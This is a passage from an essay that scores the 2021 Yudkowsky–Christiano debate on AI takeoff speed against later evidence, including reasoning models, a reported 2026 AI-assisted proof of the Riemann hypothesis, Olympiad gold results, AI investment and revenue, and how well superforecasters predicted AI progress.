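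On this point Yudkowsky was closer to the truth in 2021. He doubted that LSTMs were only three times behind, and said that a new method might look slightly better in its first demonstration but be worth four or ten times the compute a couple of years later. The study also suggests that most of the decade's efficiency gains came from one design change rather than many small steps.

The timing, however, favors Christiano. He had said that gains as large as the transformer's would become rarer, and no later change in this reconstruction reaches a fourfold gain by 2023, although the better balance between model size and the amount of training text comes close. He was slightly too cautious about the overall pace. He expected the compute needed for a given result to fall by less than half each year, while the reconstruction implies that it fell by a little more than half for the largest models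 and by far less for small ones.

These figures are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the results for 2023 are long extrapolations, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The researchers also did not test the selection of training data. Most older web datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three, but one 2024 dataset's creators claimed a tenfold gain, which would exceed Christiano's threshold if it held up.

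### Reasoning training and the trends since 2024

The study ends before the most important new method of the following years, which produced reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely known one. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, to train it to write out a long series of steps before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

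Shulman had named something similar as a sign of Yudkowsky's world: huge kinks in the loss graphs for programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. He added that the kinks would have to come from a local discovery with much more impact than the transformer, not from larger inputs. Reasoning training probably falls short of that. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Arden Berg that it was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, well below Gundlach and colleagues' own figure for the transformer. It also made models more expensive to run, which offsets some of the gain.

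Ten is still more than four, and language models were by then among the most crowded fields in technology. This is the best evidence so far against Christiano's forecast. Whether it meets his definition of an innovation depends on how much work it took. OpenAI was a large, well-funded company, and both reinforcement learning and step-by-step answers were already familiar. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model only four months after o1, which suggests that many groups were close. But as Yudkowsky had said of AlphaFold, copying is much easier than inventing.

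Progress on broader measures of ability also sped up around this time. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. In an update in January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, reported in December 2025 that progress at the frontier had almost doubled in speed around April 2024.

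These bends would not have won Cotra's bet by themselves. They are changes over calendar time, and she and Christiano had both said that breaks in the relation between model size and performance would be stronger evidence. Companies were also spending more, and the gradual view predicts acceleration. Epoch's estimated turning point is several months before the release of o1, so reasoning training may explain only part of the acceleration.

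In the December log, Yudkowsky said that AGI would take at least one more big insight, "maybe 2-4". It is not clear that reasoning training is one of them. His example of a big insight was the discovery of how to train deep networks without their internal signals exploding or dying out, and he would not say firmly whether even transformers counted as one. Christiano saw that discovery as a collection of small insights from different places, and reasoning training has a similar history.

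In the earlier chat, Christiano expected that adding layers, and perhaps changing what training rewards, would be enough to fix GPT-3's failure to really understand what was going on. Yudkowsky expected the fix to need a big architectural innovation. Reasoning models kept the transformer and changed what training rewards, which is close to what Christiano described. But Yudkowsky had also said that the missing change would let a model "do a different thing", and reasoning models arguably do that when they work through a long problem before answering.

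## Evidence from events named in advance

Because benchmark bets were so hard to agree on, Yudkowsky wanted to work backwards from the two imagined endings before trying any more formal bets. He proposed asking of an earlier event, "which prophesied world would this experience feel more like living in?" An event that both views allow can still be a useful sign if one view makes it more likely.

Yudkowsky went first, naming events that would move him toward Christiano's view. Once companies invested more than $50 billion in a single model, he would feel that he was living "at least a little more" in the Paulverse, the world as Christiano expected it to be. He would feel this much more strongly if the investment reached $10 trillion, or if ordinary, fairly good programmers earned $20 million a year. His own view did not rule these events out, but he thought Christiano's predicted them more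 narrowly. If they didn't happen, though, that would not count against Christiano's view, because it set no deadline for them.

In return, Yudkowsky wanted to know what would make Christiano worry that he was in the Eliezerverse. He had tried to find out before by asking what should not happen before world output doubled over four years. As he remembered it, Christiano had answered that nothing should happen that would double output in one year. That answer only restated the doubling test, so it gave them nothing new to look for.

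### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky then offered the example of a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Because a proof would not make anyone much money, Yudkowsky thought it had no place in Christiano's economic account, whereas his own view allowed it to happen before any economic growth.

Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky would put this above 90%. Yudkowsky replied that he was confident mainly that such growth would not come before the end of the world, and much less confident about the proof. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65% if AGI was relatively far away and 40% if it was within about five years. He thought people in a rush might never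 get around to this particular problem.

These are forecasts of different events. A proof that came after a growth boom but before the end of the world would fulfill Yudkowsky's forecast but not Christiano's. Yudkowsky therefore could not consistently have given Christiano's event a higher probability than his own figures, and the two men may have disagreed less than it appears from the numbers.

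On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers verified the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several proof checkers accepted it, including two whose developers have formally proved that the checkers cannot accept a false proof.

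The economy had not sped up by then. In October the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). So if the proof counts as automated, the event to which Christiano gave a one-in-three chance has happened.

Dividing Yudkowsky's probabilities by Christiano's roughly illustrates how strongly this evidence favors Yudkowsky's view. The ratios, 0.40/0.33 and 0.65/0.33, are about 1.2 and 2, so someone who had thought the two views equally likely would move to between 55% and 66% for Yudkowsky's. The shift is modest, even though the theorem is famous, because Christiano had never called a proof very unlikely.

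Both men had also warned against reading much into it. The day after giving his estimate, Christiano said a proof was "not that surprising". He was unsure where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things AI could do, but guessed the middle or a bit lower, since an obvious approach already seemed to be working. He also thought 7% growth was far enough off to leave plenty of time for a proof first. Yudkowsky suspected that the problem might be "unfairly targetable" by methods still far from AGI. He liked the example partly because this gave him a good chance of being proved right in public with a year or two to spare.

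### Whether the proof was automated

In 2021 neither man said how much human help an "automated" proof could involve. Alpöge gave Claude a good deal of help. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's announcement, which describes how he combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous case. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, the result seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done it alone.

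An earlier attempt supports Marcus. In August 2026, Claude worked on the hypothesis with little human input beyond encouragement. Scientific American reports that it tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet the work. It ended with a partial result about the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis. Anthropic calls this result an unintended byproduct of the original request. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for those approaches to resolve the hypothesis itself.

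On a strict reading, nobody has yet seen an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Yudkowsky chose the example to test whether AI could do extraordinary intellectual work while the economy stayed normal, and by late 2026 it could. That September, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). A problem substituted afterwards is weaker evidence than the one named in advance, but the Navier–Stokes result makes the exact amount of Alpöge's help less important.

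Yudkowsky now treats the proof as a much stronger sign than his forecast implied. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to below weapons grade, by a process that might soon reach it. He expected the methods to extend to anything people can test definitively, including improving AI's ability to build AI. He also said that people could no longer reasonably ask whether AI was only solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, since this one had been the standard warning sign for decades.

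That argument is hard to reconcile with his worry in 2021 that this problem might be well suited to machines. Naming a problem in advance prevents anyone from choosing it to fit the result, but it does not make the problem representative of other work.

Marcus doubts that it is. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and few other fields allow such exact checking. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not generalize to much else. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking.

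Both could be right, since a system can excel at mathematics and still be unreliable at negotiating contracts. For takeoff, it matters more whether AI research is like mathematics or like negotiating contracts. Much of it is easy to test, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's errors, although experiments cost far more than checking a proof. Marcus's point is therefore less reassuring about AI that improves AI than about AI that prepares tax returns.

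### Spending, salaries and growth

None of the three signs that Yudkowsky offered Christiano has clearly appeared. Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is about a hundredth of $50 billion. Big technology companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in data centers and chips, but they use these to train many models and serve customers, so the totals do not show what any one model cost.

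But a single company could now raise $50 billion. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Alpöge announced his proof the next day, and Marcus reports that it hardly moved the share price in after-hours trading. In 2021 Yudkowsky had imagined the opposite order, in which a stunning machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis persuaded Jeff Bezos to invest $50 billion in a successor model, and that model ended the world. He thought this just as plausible as a story driven by economic progress.

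In early 2022 Christiano said he did not expect the other two signs either. He thought nobody would spend $10 trillion training one model until the world had faced the risk from misaligned AI, and he never expected many programmers to earn even $10 million. The absence of these signs therefore does not count against him. He suggested less extreme versions, such as a $1 billion training run, and assumed he considered them much more likely than Yudkowsky did.

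He also offered a bet on growth. He gave a 25% chance that, before 2045, the world would have four consecutive years of more than 10% real growth clearly due to automation. Since he thought such a boom unlikely, growth of 3.1% in 2026 is hardly a surprise for him. Low growth would be more of a problem for his view if it continued once AI could do most paid work.

### Christiano's warning signs

Most of the events that would have worried Christiano involved powerful AI with a strangely small economic role. One was AI that could run a fully automated factory that builds more factories, if companies did not deploy it or it had only mild effects. Another was AI that could fully replace human programmers while total investment in improving it was still small. A third was a DeepMind demonstration that created, say, ten times as much value as the company had spent on research.

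Programming has come closest to a test. In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Engineers still direct and review that work, so AI has not fully replaced them. Investment grew large while the systems still needed supervision, which is the order Christiano expected.

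In 2021 Christiano said that no deep learning lab was close to paying for itself, and that investors were paying for the hope of future wins. Yudkowsky regretted that Christiano's view could not be tested yet, because he thought the world might end before most labs earned back their costs. He recalled DeepMind claiming to have repaid a third of Google's investment by improving the cooling of Google's server rooms, but Christiano was skeptical.

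The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026. Marcus argues that AI is still not profitable enough to justify the investment. Even so, customers are paying large sums for imperfect AI, which the gradual view predicts and Yudkowsky's view allows. But $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the world economy, which exceeds $100 trillion, so these companies can grow very fast without noticeably affecting the doubling test.

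### The Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a forecast with a deadline. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which secondary-school students try to solve six problems over two days. Christiano put the chance of an AI being able to win a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving a contest's hardest problem below 4%.

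When Christiano restated the forecasts in early 2022, he explained how he would keep score. A bit of epistemic credit doubles the weight that an observer gives one forecaster relative to the other. With the forecasts taken as exactly 8% and 16%, the stakes were:

| Outcome by 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 8% | 16% | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 92% | 84% | About 1/8 bit to Christiano |

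Christiano said that an AI winning gold would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to 40%. He would change his mind less if AI won in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. Neither man had studied the question closely, and Christiano agreed that observers could reasonably update less than his scoring implied.

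In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five of the six problems. Each model scored 35 of 42 points, exactly enough for gold. Olympiad coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medalists grade its model's answers.

People disagreed about whether this met the terms. The forecast took its conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, whose rules required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest, and neither company had done so. But Yudkowsky had objected to that rule in 2021 and forecast only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. The mathematician Terence Tao raised the broader concern that scores can depend heavily on how many attempts a system makes in parallel and who picks the best one. This makes it hard to compare the models with students, but it gives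 little reason to doubt that the capability existed, so Yudkowsky won on the terms he had stated.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were weak evidence of new abilities because the problems were unusually lopsided in difficulty. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. Google had already announced in May 2025 that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and its specialized system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 from the 2024 contest. Epoch AI concluded that the main advance was reliability, since the models solved all five problems with a single submission and no logical gaps.

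Christiano had foreseen this kind of luck. He thought an AI with four contests to try might well meet one whose problems happened to suit it, so he gave a higher probability to winning gold than to solving the hardest problem. Because his 8% already allowed for luck, Yudkowsky still deserves the credit for the gold forecast. Christiano had been more confident that the hardest Olympiad problems would be very hard for machines, and he was right about the sixth problem. But Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis only sixteen months later, so the difficulty of those problems turned out to be a poor guide to how long mathematics would remain hard for AI.

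### How superforecasters did

Cotra had also suggested looking for bets among predictions about machine learning where Yudkowsky would defer to superforecasters and Christiano would disagree with them. Christiano was willing. Yudkowsky said he would give Christiano credit for beating the superforecasters, but he would not promise to bet on their side, because they had failed to foresee the success of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo.

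Yudkowsky's caution was wise. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3% on average, and experts in the field put it at 8.6%. If Yudkowsky had adopted the superforecasters' estimate, Christiano would have won the exchange with his 8%.

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did so by the most and AI experts by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that figure by July.

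Mathematics surprised forecasters even more. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. He notes that many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date.

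These errors make superforecasters a poor neutral baseline for the takeoff debate. Anyone who consistently bet on faster progress than the superforecasters predicted would have done well, whether they expected AI to improve along a steep, smooth curve or in sudden jumps.
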